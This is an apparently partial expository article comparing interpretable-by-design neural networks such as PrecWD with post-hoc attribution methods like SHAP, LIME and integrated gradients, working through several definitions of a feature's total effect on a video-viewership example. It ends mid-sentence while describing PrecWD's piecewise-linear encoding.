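# Interpretable deep models that report each feature's total effect, compared with post-hoc attribution

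## What does it mean for a model to explain itself?

A machine-learning model is interpretable if a person can work out from its structure how each input affects the output. Linear regression is the standard example, and a deep neural network is the standard counterexample because it spreads the influence of every input over thousands or millions of internal numbers. To address this, some researchers build networks with a readable structure, so that users can see an input's effect in the model itself. Others leave the network as it is and, after training, run a separate procedure that credits a share of each prediction to each input.

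Xie and Liu (2021), in *Unbox the Black-box*, predicted the average daily views of YouTube videos, a figure that video-sharing sites use to pay creators. Their inputs were the videos themselves and descriptive measures such as the readability and sentiment of the narration. Their network, Precise Wide-and-Deep Learning (PrecWD), joins a linear model to a deep one and reports how much the prediction changes when a measure rises by one unit. A creator with limited time would want such a number to help decide whether to cut five minutes or simplify the script. Three inputs (length, readability and sentiment) are enough to show why this number is easy to get from some models and hard to get from others.

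### Coefficients, curves and interactions

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as a video's length in minutes. A prediction function $f$ takes the values of all the features and returns a number, such as the video's predicted daily views. Training selects $f$ from a family of candidate functions by bringing its outputs close to the recorded views of past videos. $f$ is then fixed. An explanation of the model describes $f$ and doesn't establish whether real viewers behave as $f$ implies.

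The simplest family is linear:

$$f(x) = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3$$

Suppose $x_1$ is a video's length in minutes and training sets its coefficient $w_1$ to 30. With readability and sentiment held fixed, each extra minute then raises the prediction by 30 views, whether the video is a three-minute clip or a three-hour lecture. The coefficient fully describes how length affects this model's predictions, but it probably describes real videos poorly. Xie and Liu point out that an extra minute should matter a lot when a video lasts a few minutes and hardly at all when it lasts hours.

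A generalized additive model keeps the sum and replaces each straight line with a curve:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_3(x_3)$$

The left side is the expected outcome, passed through a link function $g$. For a quantity such as daily views, $g$ can be the identity, which leaves the number unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is usually the logit, so the curves add up on the log-odds scale. The curve $f_1$ might climb steeply over the first ten minutes and then flatten. Modellers fit such curves with smooth splines, many small decision trees, or one small neural network per feature. By convention, each curve averages zero over the data, which makes $\beta_0$ the average prediction. With the identity link, going from 12 to 13 minutes changes the prediction by $f_1(13) - f_1(12)$, regardless of the script.

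The weakness of an additive model is that a sum of one-feature curves cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates the problem with bicycle rental data. On working days rentals peak at the morning and evening commute, and on days off they rise to one broad peak around midday. An additive model has a single curve for the hour, so it averages the two patterns and predicts worse.

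The usual fix is to add terms for selected pairs of features, $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$, each of which a reader can inspect as a heatmap. This improves accuracy but makes the model harder to read. In the bicycle example, the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven heatmaps. Each pair's contribution also belongs to both features jointly, so the prediction no longer splits into one amount per feature.

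The same is true in the video case. Suppose the model contains the terms $-20 \times \text{length} + 1 \times \text{length} \times \text{readability}$, with length in minutes and readability scored from 0 to 100. An extra minute adds 40 views for a script that scores 60 but removes 10 views for a script that scores 10. The effect of length has no single value, but anyone who knows the readability can compute it from the formula.

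### Why a deep network has no coefficient to read

A small neural network for the same task could look like this:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_k v_k \max(0,\; a_k + w_{k1}x_1 + w_{k2}x_2 + w_{k3}x_3)$$

Each term $k$ is a hidden unit that computes a weighted sum of all three features and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Length therefore has a weight in every unit. A very small increase in length changes the prediction at a rate of $\sum v_k w_{k1}$, summed over the active units, which are those with a positive sum. Which units are active depends on length, readability and sentiment together, so the rate differs from video to video. Further layers make the effect of length harder to trace, because their units take the outputs of earlier units as input instead of the original features.

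Anyone with the model's file can inspect every weight. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, compare the situation to a pseudo-random number generator, whose output a person could predict in principle but not in practice.

### Explanations built in, and explanations added afterwards

An intrinsically interpretable model is one whose own structure provides the explanation. Its designer restricts its form before training, for instance to a short list of rules or a sum of curves. A post-hoc method extracts information from an existing model without changing the model or its predictions. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Interpretable machine learning*, calling the two approaches model-based and post hoc. Researchers define interpretability and explainability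 in various ways, and Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) devote an appendix of *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* to these definitions.

Murdoch and colleagues retell a hospital example that shows the benefit of a model that is readable by design. Researchers fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, using 46 features, to predict who would die within 60 days. In the model, asthma lowered the predicted risk. But asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the asthma patients in the data had survived because doctors treated them aggressively. A hospital that ranked patients by the model's output would have given patients with asthma lower priority. The researchers saw the error because they could inspect the model's asthma term directly.

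Three post-hoc methods recur in the literature, and all three produce attributions, which are shares of one prediction credited to individual features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method must measure the prediction against a reference point, stated or not.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model around one input. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the procedure generates many perturbed copies of the input, runs the original model on each copy, and weights the copies by their closeness to the original. It then fits a linear model $g$ to those outputs by minimizing

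$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ is a perturbed copy, $z'$ is its simplified description and $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the result short. For text, a copy is the same document with some words missing; for a video described by three numbers, it would be a video with somewhat different numbers. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation, and they apply to the neighbourhood of that one input.

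SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the average prediction, which is the best guess when no feature is known, and reveal the features one at a time until the guess equals the actual prediction. Each feature gets credit for the change that occurs when its value comes in. Because that change can depend on what is already known, SHAP averages it over all possible orders:

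$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. With three features there are six orders. Length comes first in two of them and last in two, so the change from adding it first and the change from adding it last each get a weight of one third. The changes from adding it after only readability or only sentiment get one sixth each. The credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. In a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. If the coefficient for length is 30 and the average video lasts 10 minutes, a 12-minute video gets a credit of 60 views for its length.

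Integrated gradients is a method for networks with usable slopes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a feature at a given point, is a deep network's natural analogue of a coefficient. But it can be zero where a feature plainly mattered. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards, so at $x = 2$ its gradient is zero. Their method picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for absence, such as an all-black picture, moves in a straight line from there to the actual input, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

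$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the result is 1. In general, the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the prediction at the baseline. This property is called completeness.

### Faithful, plausible, accurate

Suppose a deep network predicts few views for a long lecture, and the prediction is explained by the lecture's length. Creators will probably accept this explanation, since many already believe that long videos lose viewers. If the network was responding to the difficult script instead, they now believe something false about it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for distinguishing faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction, from plausibility, which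 is how convincing the explanation is to people. The asthma term was useful because it was faithful but not plausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against inferring faithfulness from how well people do with an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. This matters for PrecWD because Xie and Liu adopt definitions of interpretability based on users' trust and on how useful the interpretation is for a task. Both are reasonable goals, but they concern the explanation's effect on users, not whether it is faithful to the model.

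It is less clear how to test for faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem because nobody can directly observe a language model's decision process, and the proxy tests researchers use instead rest on different assumptions and can give different results. A model with three numerical inputs is easier to test. Anyone can change one input, run the model again and compare the outputs, although this only checks claims about the output, not about the steps in between.

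Murdoch and colleagues separate two kinds of accuracy along similar lines. Predictive accuracy is how well the model approximates the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, is how well an interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned. Errors can enter at either stage, so a creator can get bad advice from a perfect description of a bad viewership model or from a bad description of a good one.

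### The dispute

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original everywhere would equal it and make it unnecessary. Even when the two models' outputs closely agree, they may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history in the data. Xie and Liu make a similar criticism of SHAP and LIME.

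The inventors of post-hoc methods accept much of the premise. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, so they aim for fidelity near one input instead. Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The case for post-hoc methods rests on complex models, which people use for their accuracy and for which an approximate explanation may be better than none.

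Much therefore depends on whether restricting a model makes it less accurate. Murdoch and colleagues think it can, because constraints shrink the set of functions available, and they recommend built-in interpretability mainly where the underlying relationship is fairly simple. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results and fix the data brought significant improvements. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) extends the claim to image recognition. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off on modern additive models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and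 colleagues (2026) regard the result as strong evidence against the trade-off, though limited to a narrow range of model types.

Predicting viewership fits neither position neatly, because length and readability are the kind of features Rudin has in mind and raw footage is not. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving on to additive ones, and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. That seems sensible whichever position is right in general.

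A model that is readable by design can still mislead. Billa and colleagues write that such models guarantee an exact explanation, but Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. They cite attention, a mechanism that assigns visible weights to parts of an input. Researchers treated those weights as explanations until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. The guarantee seems to us to hold for linear and additive models as a matter of arithmetic, since the coefficients or curves are the whole of $f$.

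When only part of a network is readable, the readable weights may not show a feature's total effect, because they leave out whatever the rest of the network does with that feature.

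## What is a feature's total effect?

Xie and Liu define a feature's total effect as the change in the prediction when the feature rises by one unit. The definition doesn't specify how to treat the other features. This choice matters in models with interactions, though not in linear models, and different fields have made it differently, often under similar names. Xie and Liu give one formula that holds the other features at fixed values and another that averages over them, using samples from a generative network.

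### A model with two features

Suppose a model predicts how far a video's daily views will lie above or below its channel's usual figure, in thousands. It has two yes-or-no features: $a$ is 1 if the script is in plain language, and $b$ is 1 if the video runs longer than ten minutes. The model is

$$f(a,b) = 2a - b + 3ab$$

which gives four possible predictions:

| | short ($b=0$) | long ($b=1$) |
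|---|---|---|
| technical script ($a=0$) | 0 | −1 |
| plain script ($a=1$) | 2 | 4 |

Half of the videos in the data have plain scripts, and half of all the videos are long. The two features are correlated, with 40% of videos plain and long, 40% technical and short, 10% plain and short, and 10% technical and long.

The linear weight of $a$ is 2, which is how much a plain script adds to a short video, because the term $3ab$ vanishes when $b=0$. The weight therefore depends on which video length the modeller coded as $b=0$. If short videos were coded as $b=1$ instead, the formula for the same four predictions would be $5a - 1 + b - 3ab$, and the weight of $a$ would be 5.

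### Changing the feature at one input

The most direct reading of "total effect" keeps everything else about one video as it is, changes the feature and runs the model again. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, call the result a forward marginal effect:

$$\text{fME}(x, h) = f(x_j + h,\; x_{-j}) - f(x)$$

Here $x_j$ is the feature of interest, $h$ is the step size and $x_{-j}$ is all the other features. For a long video with a technical script, raising $a$ from 0 to 1 moves the prediction from −1 to 4, a change of 5. At the input (1,1), the script is already plain and $a$ cannot rise further, but stepping down to $a=0$ covers the same gap in the other direction, so in this sense the unit change there is also 5.

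Economists and other applied researchers more often use the derivative, the slope of $f$ at the starting point. Scholbeck and colleagues advise against it for non-linear models because people read the slope as the effect of a one-unit change, and the function may curve away from its tangent over that distance. In one of their illustrations, the resulting error is almost as large as the actual change in the prediction. A decision tree's predictions form flat steps, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere, even where a one-unit change would alter the prediction.

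The forward difference is exact for any model, but it describes only the two endpoints, so Scholbeck and colleagues pair it with a measure of how far the function departs from a straight line between them. The step can also land where the model has seen no data. When they trained a random forest on a single feature ranging from −5 to 5, the one-unit changes became erratic for starting points above 4. *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) provides software that applies the method using only a trained model and a data set.

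### Averaging the change

A plain script adds 5 for a long video and 2 for a short one. Half of the videos are long, so the average change is $\tfrac12 \cdot 5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 3.5$.

Partial dependence gives the same number by another route. It sets the feature to one value $v$ in every row of the data, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the predictions:

$$\text{PD}_a(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, b_i)$$

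With a plain script everywhere, half of the predictions are 2 and half are 4, so the average is 3. With a technical script everywhere, half are 0 and half are −1, so the average is −0.5. The difference is 3.5.

Two averages are easy to confuse when a feature has many values. An average marginal effect moves each row up one unit from its own value, whereas a difference in partial dependence starts every row from the same value. Scholbeck and colleagues show that the two coincide when the prediction is linear in the feature. If $f(x) = x^2$, with half of the data at 0 and half at 4, the average marginal effect of one unit is $(1+9)/2 = 5$, while partial dependence rises by 1 between 0 and 1 and by 9 between 4 and 5. A creator asking about the thirteenth minute needs the difference in partial dependence, because the answer should depend on the starting length.

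An average can also hide effects that cancel. In the earlier model with the terms $-20 \times \text{length} + 1 \times \text{length} \times \text{readability}$, an extra minute adds 10 views when readability is 30 and removes 10 views when readability is 10. If the data held equal numbers of each, the average effect would be zero, even though length affects the views of every video. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore use a regression tree to find groups of cases with similar effects, and recommend reporting a separate average for each group.

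Another common summary is the slope at the average input. In *NIMO*, Xu, Negri and Roth (2025) design a network whose linear coefficients equal this slope. In the example, the slope of $f$ with respect to $a$ is $2 + 3b$, which is again 3.5 at the average $b = 0.5$. But a video is either long or not, so no actual video has $b = 0.5$.

### What correlation does to an average

Partial dependence treats a plain script as equally likely to go with a short or a long video, but in the data 80% of plain-script videos are long. The calculation therefore gives heavy weight to rare combinations, and under stronger correlation it would rely on combinations that never occur. If $a$ and $b$ always agreed, the formulas $4a$, $4b$ and $2a - b + 3ab$ would fit the data equally well, since each gives 0 at (0,0) and 4 at (1,1), but their average changes for $a$ would be 4, 0 and 3.5.

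One way to stay within the data is to compare the average prediction for videos that have plain scripts with the average for videos that don't:

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid a=1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid a=0]$$

The first average is $0.8 \cdot 4 + 0.2 \cdot 2 = 3.6$. The second is $0.8 \cdot 0 + 0.2 \cdot (-1) = -0.2$. The difference in conditional averages is 3.8.

This number is the sum of two parts. Among the plain-script videos, the script itself changes the prediction by $0.8 \cdot 5 + 0.2 \cdot 2 = 4.4$ on average. But 80% of these videos are long, compared with 20% of the technical ones, and length lowers the prediction by 1 when the script is technical. This contributes $(0.8 - 0.2) \cdot (-1) = -0.6$, and $4.4 - 0.6 = 3.8$. The second part would remain even if the model did not use the script. For the model $f = -b$, the conditional difference for $a$ is still −0.6. *Visualizing the Effects of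 Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) compares this to the bias that arises when a regression leaves out a relevant variable.

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (the usual citation is a 2020 version by Apley and Zhu), averages small changes instead of whole predictions:

$$\text{ALE}_j(x) = \int_{z_0}^{x} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \,\Big|\, X_j = z\right] dz \;-\; \text{constant}$$

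The lower limit $z_0$ lies near the smallest observed value, and the constant makes the curve average zero. In practice, the analyst cuts the feature's range into intervals. For each case in an interval, the analyst moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge, holds the other features fixed and records the change in the prediction. The analyst then averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right to get the curve. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 intervals with roughly equal numbers of cases. The step from twelve to thirteen minutes uses only videos of about that length, so the model never predicts for a two-minute clip stretched to an hour. Each change compares two predictions for the same video, so the other features' own contributions cancel.

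Apley fitted a regression tree to 200 simulated cases with two strongly correlated features and the outcome $x_1 + x_2^2$, then compared the three kinds of average. The conditional averages blended the two features' effects. Partial dependence was far off at low values of $x_1$, where it relied on the tree's extrapolations to combinations absent from the data, while the accumulated effects came close to the true line and parabola. Apley then added noise to the outcome, fitted neural networks to 50 fresh data sets and found the same contrast, even though the networks explained about 97% of the variance. Partial dependence can therefore mislead even when the model is accurate. The curves correctly averaged the models' predictions, but many of those predictions were arbitrary in regions without data.

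In the plain-script example, accumulated local effects also give 3.5. A yes-or-no feature needs only one interval, which contains every video, so the calculation is the same average of 5 and 2. The methods can give different results when a feature has many values. Apley's example is $f = x_1 x_2$, where both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Partial dependence on $x_1$ is flat, because $x_2$ averages zero. Accumulated local effects use the slope with respect to $x_1$, which is $x_2$ and averages $\rho z$ among cases with $x_1 = z$. Accumulating these averages gives a parabola proportional to $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$. Apley argues that with an interaction this strong, nobody should read a one-feature curve without the curve for the pair, and doesn't claim that the parabola is the right answer. That argument seems right to us, and it applies to every average in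 this section.

Measures of a feature's overall importance can also be based on either marginal or conditional distributions. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that the two versions often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated.

### Sharing the credit for one prediction

SHAP and integrated gradients instead divide a prediction among the features. If a model predicts 4 for a long video with a plain script, these methods estimate how much of the 4 comes from the script and how much from the length.

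SHAP's reference point, the average prediction over the correlated data, is $0.4 \cdot 0 + 0.1 \cdot 2 + 0.1 \cdot (-1) + 0.4 \cdot 4 = 1.7$. When only one feature is known, the common version draws the other from its marginal distribution, meaning its overall frequencies in the data regardless of the known feature. If only the plain script is known, the expected prediction is $\tfrac12(2+4) = 3$. If only the length is known, it is $\tfrac12(-1+4) = 1.5$. The script's credit is the average over the two possible orders:

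$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\bigl[(3 - 1.7) + (4 - 1.5)\bigr] = \tfrac12(1.3 + 2.5) = 1.9$$

The length gets $\tfrac12[(1.5-1.7)+(4-3)] = 0.4$, and the two credits add up to $4 - 1.7 = 2.3$.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) treats the two brackets as separate quantities. The first, 1.3, is the feature's standalone effect, or how much the plain script changes the prediction when placed in randomly chosen videos. The second, 2.5, is its effect in context, or how much the prediction falls when a randomly chosen script replaces the plain one. It is half of the unit change of 5 because half of the replacement scripts are already plain. The difference of 1.2 measures interaction and is zero when the model is additive in the feature. A single SHAP value doesn't show this difference. Across eight real data sets, Oh classified features by how they acted, such as alone, amplified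 by other features or switched off by them. Between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values fell into different classes.

A feature's credit also depends on the distribution used for the unknown feature. Sarpong and Commey distinguish the marginal version from a conditional one, in which the unknown feature keeps its correlation with the known one, and note that the two agree only if the features are independent. In the conditional version, the expected prediction is 3.6 given the script and $0.8 \cdot 4 + 0.2 \cdot (-1) = 3$ given the length. The script's credit falls from 1.9 to $\tfrac12[(3.6-1.7)+(4-3)] = 1.45$, and the length's rises from 0.4 to 0.85.

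For integrated gradients, take (0,0) as the baseline. On the straight line from there to (1,1), both features equal $\alpha$ and the slope with respect to $a$ is $2 + 3\alpha$, so the script's attribution is

$$\int_0^1 (2 + 3\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5$$

The length gets the remaining 0.5. The script's attribution matches the average change of 3.5 only by coincidence. In the average change, $b$ averages one half because half of the videos are long, while in integrated gradients it does so because the path runs evenly from 0 to 1. If 90% of the videos were long, the average change would be $2 + 3 \cdot 0.9 = 4.7$, but integrated gradients would still give 3.5. With a long, technical video as the baseline, the script's attribution would be 5.

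### Shares of variance

"Total effect" has yet another meaning in sensitivity analysis, the field that traces uncertainty in a model's output back to uncertainty in its inputs. Its total index for $a$ is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other feature is known:

$$T_a = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid b)\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

The index is easiest to interpret when the features are independent, so suppose that all four types of video are equally common. Among long videos the predictions are −1 and 4, with a variance of 6.25. Among short ones they are 0 and 2, with a variance of 1. The average of these two variances is 3.625, and dividing it by the overall variance of 3.6875 gives a $T_a$ of 0.98. The index for $b$ is 0.17. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each is a "total" effect, which includes all the variance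 from the interaction.

With the original correlation, $T_a$ drops to $2.32/4.01 = 0.58$, because a video's length now carries most of the information about its script. The index has no sign and isn't measured in views. It can help a modeller decide which inputs to measure more carefully, but a creator can't use it to tell whether a plain script helps or hurts.

### When the numbers agree

Removing the term $3ab$ leaves the additive model $f = 2a - b$, and most of the disagreement goes away. The table gives each quantity for the original case, for the same model with independent features, and for the additive model with the original correlation.

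| Quantity for feature $a$ | $2a-b+3ab$, correlated | $2a-b+3ab$, independent | $2a-b$, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weight | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit change at (1,1), $b$ held fixed | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Average change (partial dependence) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Accumulated local effects | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Difference in conditional averages | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| SHAP value at (1,1), marginal version | 1.9 | 2.125 | 1 |
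| Integrated gradients from (0,0) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

In the additive model, a plain script adds 2 to every video, so the choice of videos to average over no longer matters. The SHAP value is 1 because SHAP compares the script with the average script, which counts as half plain. A technical script would get −1, so the two values still differ by 2. The conditional difference still differs from 2, because the correlation between script style and length is enough on its own to mix in the effect of length.

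The middle column shows the opposite case, with interaction but no correlation. When features are independent, a function splits uniquely into its average, a part for each feature alone (its main effect) and a part for each combination of features. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature's SHAP value as its own part plus an equal share of every combination it belongs to. At (1,1) the average is 1.25, the script's own part is 1.75, the length's is 0.25 and the joint part is 0.75. The script gets half of the joint part, so its SHAP value is $1.75 + 0.375 = 2.125$. The unit change is larger because it includes the whole change in the joint part and covers the full distance from technical to plain.

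### Which number to act on

A creator has a long video with a technical script. The model predicts −1, and rewriting the script would raise the prediction to 4. Of the quantities above, only the unit change at that input, with the length held fixed, is guaranteed to equal this gain of 5.

SHAP gives the technical script a credit of −2.35 in this video. The negative sign correctly suggests that the script is a problem, but fixing it would raise the prediction by 5, not 2.35. The change in the script's credit doesn't equal the gain either, because that credit rises by only 4.25, from −2.35 to 1.9. The other 0.75 is credited to the length, which rises from −0.35 to 0.4 even though the length itself hasn't changed. These credits can help explain why this video's prediction is below average, but someone deciding what to change needs the difference between the predictions with and without the change.

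An average is appropriate for a decision about many videos if it covers only the videos the decision affects. Suppose a channel plans to rewrite the scripts of all its technical videos. Only 20% of these videos are long, so the average change in their predictions is $0.2 \cdot 5 + 0.8 \cdot 2 = 2.6$, well below the 3.5 for the whole collection.

### From the model to the world

A new script may change more than the script. Plain explanations often take more words, so rewriting could push a short video past ten minutes. A causal total effect includes such knock-on changes. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, compute it by adding a causal model of the features, which specifies how the others respond when someone sets one of them. For the average prediction, the effect of $a$ is

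$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(a=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(a=0)]$$

where $do(a=1)$ means that someone makes the script plain, as opposed to finding a video whose script is already plain.

The data and the prediction model don't determine this number. If the whole correlation arises because the script influences the length, then setting $a$ also shifts $b$, and the effect is 3.8, the same as the conditional difference. If the correlation arises because the length influences the script, or because experienced creators prefer both plain language and long videos, then setting $a$ doesn't change $b$, and the effect is 3.5. For the single video at (1,1), the change is 5 if the length stays the same and 4 if a technical script would have made the video short.

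Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence always shows only a feature's direct effect, excluding any effect it has by changing other features. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that marginal Shapley attributions also miss the influence a feature has through others, while conditional ones can credit a feature with the effect of its cause.

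The causal total effect above is an effect on the model's prediction, not on real viewers, even when the causal model of the features is good. Loftus and colleagues simulated graduates' salaries from parental income and school funding, giving parental income a negative direct effect. A random forest trained on the simulated data learned a positive one, so a correct explanation of the forest would report an effect with the wrong sign.

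Xie and Liu report that one more unit of transcript readability raises the predicted daily views of a health video by about 757. They suggest that viewers looking for medical information prefer scripts that are easy to follow. But organizations that can afford good writers may also have better presenters and larger audiences, and a model that predicts well will use readability as a sign of all three. Loftus and colleagues cite an earlier result on when partial dependence shows a feature's total effect on the real outcome. Roughly, the other features must account for the common causes of the feature and the outcome, they must not include consequences of the feature, and the model must have learned the relationship correctly. If plain writing makes videos longer, a model that includes length breaks the second condition.

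The first condition is especially hard to meet with video, because much of what influences both the script and the audience is in the footage but not in any list of features. Nakamura, Breuer and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments*, argue that this makes standard causal methods fail. Their method reproduces each video with a generative model and uses that model's internal representation as a stand-in for the unlisted content.

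## How does a network combine piecewise-linear terms and feature pairs?

Anyone can compute the effects in the last section for any prediction function. PrecWD's prediction function is the sum of four outputs, which come from piecewise-linear curves, products of feature pairs, a deep network, and a second network that processes the footage itself. The footage network is new to PrecWD, while the other three parts come from a line of models first used in an app store.

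### From app recommendations to video views

Cheng, Koc and colleagues (2016), in *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems*, describe a model that ranks apps for visitors to Google Play by estimating the probability that a visitor will install each app on a shortlist. A linear model can memorize specific combinations, for instance that people who have Netflix tend to install Pandora when the store shows it to them. It does so with a product feature that equals 1 when a person has Netflix and is shown Pandora, and 0 otherwise. But it learns nothing about combinations that never occurred in the training data. A deep network represents each user trait and each app as a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and can generalize to new combinations, but it sometimes recommends irrelevant apps to people with unusual tastes.

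Cheng and colleagues put the two side by side and add their outputs:

$$P(\text{install}) = \sigma\bigl(w_{\text{wide}}^\top [x, \phi(x)] + w_{\text{deep}}^\top a + b\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $\phi(x)$ is the list of chosen products, $a$ is the output of the deep network's last layer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each training step adjusts the linear and deep parts together to reduce the error of their sum. The linear part needs only a small number of products because it just has to make up for the deep part's weaknesses, whereas separately trained models would each have to predict well alone. In a three-week live test, the combined model raised installations by 3.9% over the linear model then in use.

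Google built this model to recommend apps, not for interpretability. Its linear part has one visible weight per feature, and other researchers soon began using those weights to explain the whole network. This is questionable because joint training fits the weights to complement the deep part.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable neural network model through piecewise linear approximation*, set out to make the visible part more informative. Their model, PiLiD (Piecewise Linear and Deep), replaces the single weight per feature with a curve made of straight segments:

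$$f(x) = w_0 + \sum_j u_j(x_j) + u(x_1, \dots, x_m)$$

The first two terms form a generalized additive model, and the last is a deep network that takes all the features. In one of the data sets, on the skill of computer game players, the curve for age rises and then falls, which a single weight could not have shown. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because players gain experience and later lose speed.

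Guo and colleagues also changed how training begins. PiLiD's deep part starts from random weights, as networks normally do, but its curves start from an ordinary linear regression on the piecewise features, so they already account for as much of the outcome as they can alone. On simulated data with known curves, this start produced curves close to the true ones. A random start sometimes predicted just as well but failed to recover the true curves, so good predictions don't guarantee that the visible curves are right. The 2020 loss function has only an ordinary penalty on the size of all the weights, although Xie and Liu credit PiLiD with several penalty terms that limit the deep part's influence on the linear part. The starting point seems to be what mostly limits that influence.

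A variant called PiLiB splits the deep network into small blocks, limits how many features each block can use, and adds a penalty that favours pairs. A reader can then plot what a block has learned. In a spam filter, for example, long runs of capital letters combined with little use of the word "receive" pointed to spam. PiLiB was less accurate than PiLiD on all four real data sets in the 2020 paper. The journal version, *An Interpretable Deep Learning-based Model for Decision-making through Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2025), keeps the two-part design and the variant, and presents them as tools for management decisions.

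Xie, Chai and Liu (2022) introduced the next model in the line, GAN-PiWAD, in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Approach to Understand Health Misinformation Transmission on YouTube*. It predicts the daily views of 4,445 misinformation videos from 854 features per video. The model keeps the piecewise curves and the deep network and adds a part for feature pairs, on the grounds that features from different media work together. For instance, good visuals can make a spoken message easier to follow. A generative network, also new, produces artificial feature values for calculating total effects and is not used for prediction.

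PrecWD, whose journal version appeared in 2023, includes all of this and adds the footage network and a final step that keeps the prediction from going below zero.

| Model | Single features | Feature pairs | Deep network | Further parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide & Deep (2016) | one weight each | products chosen by hand | yes | none |
| PiLiD (2020) | piecewise-linear curves | only inside the deep network | yes | none |
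| GAN-PiWAD (2022) | piecewise-linear curves | all products, weighted by attention | yes | generative network for effects |
| PrecWD (2023) | piecewise-linear curves | all products, weighted by attention | yes | generative network, footage network, floor at zero |

### The piecewise-linear part

PrecWD takes its encoding of single features from PiLiD. For each feature, it finds the smallest and largest values in the data and cuts the range between them into intervals of equal width, with edges $t_0, t_1, \dots, t_\gamma$. It then replaces the feature's value $x$ with one number per interval:

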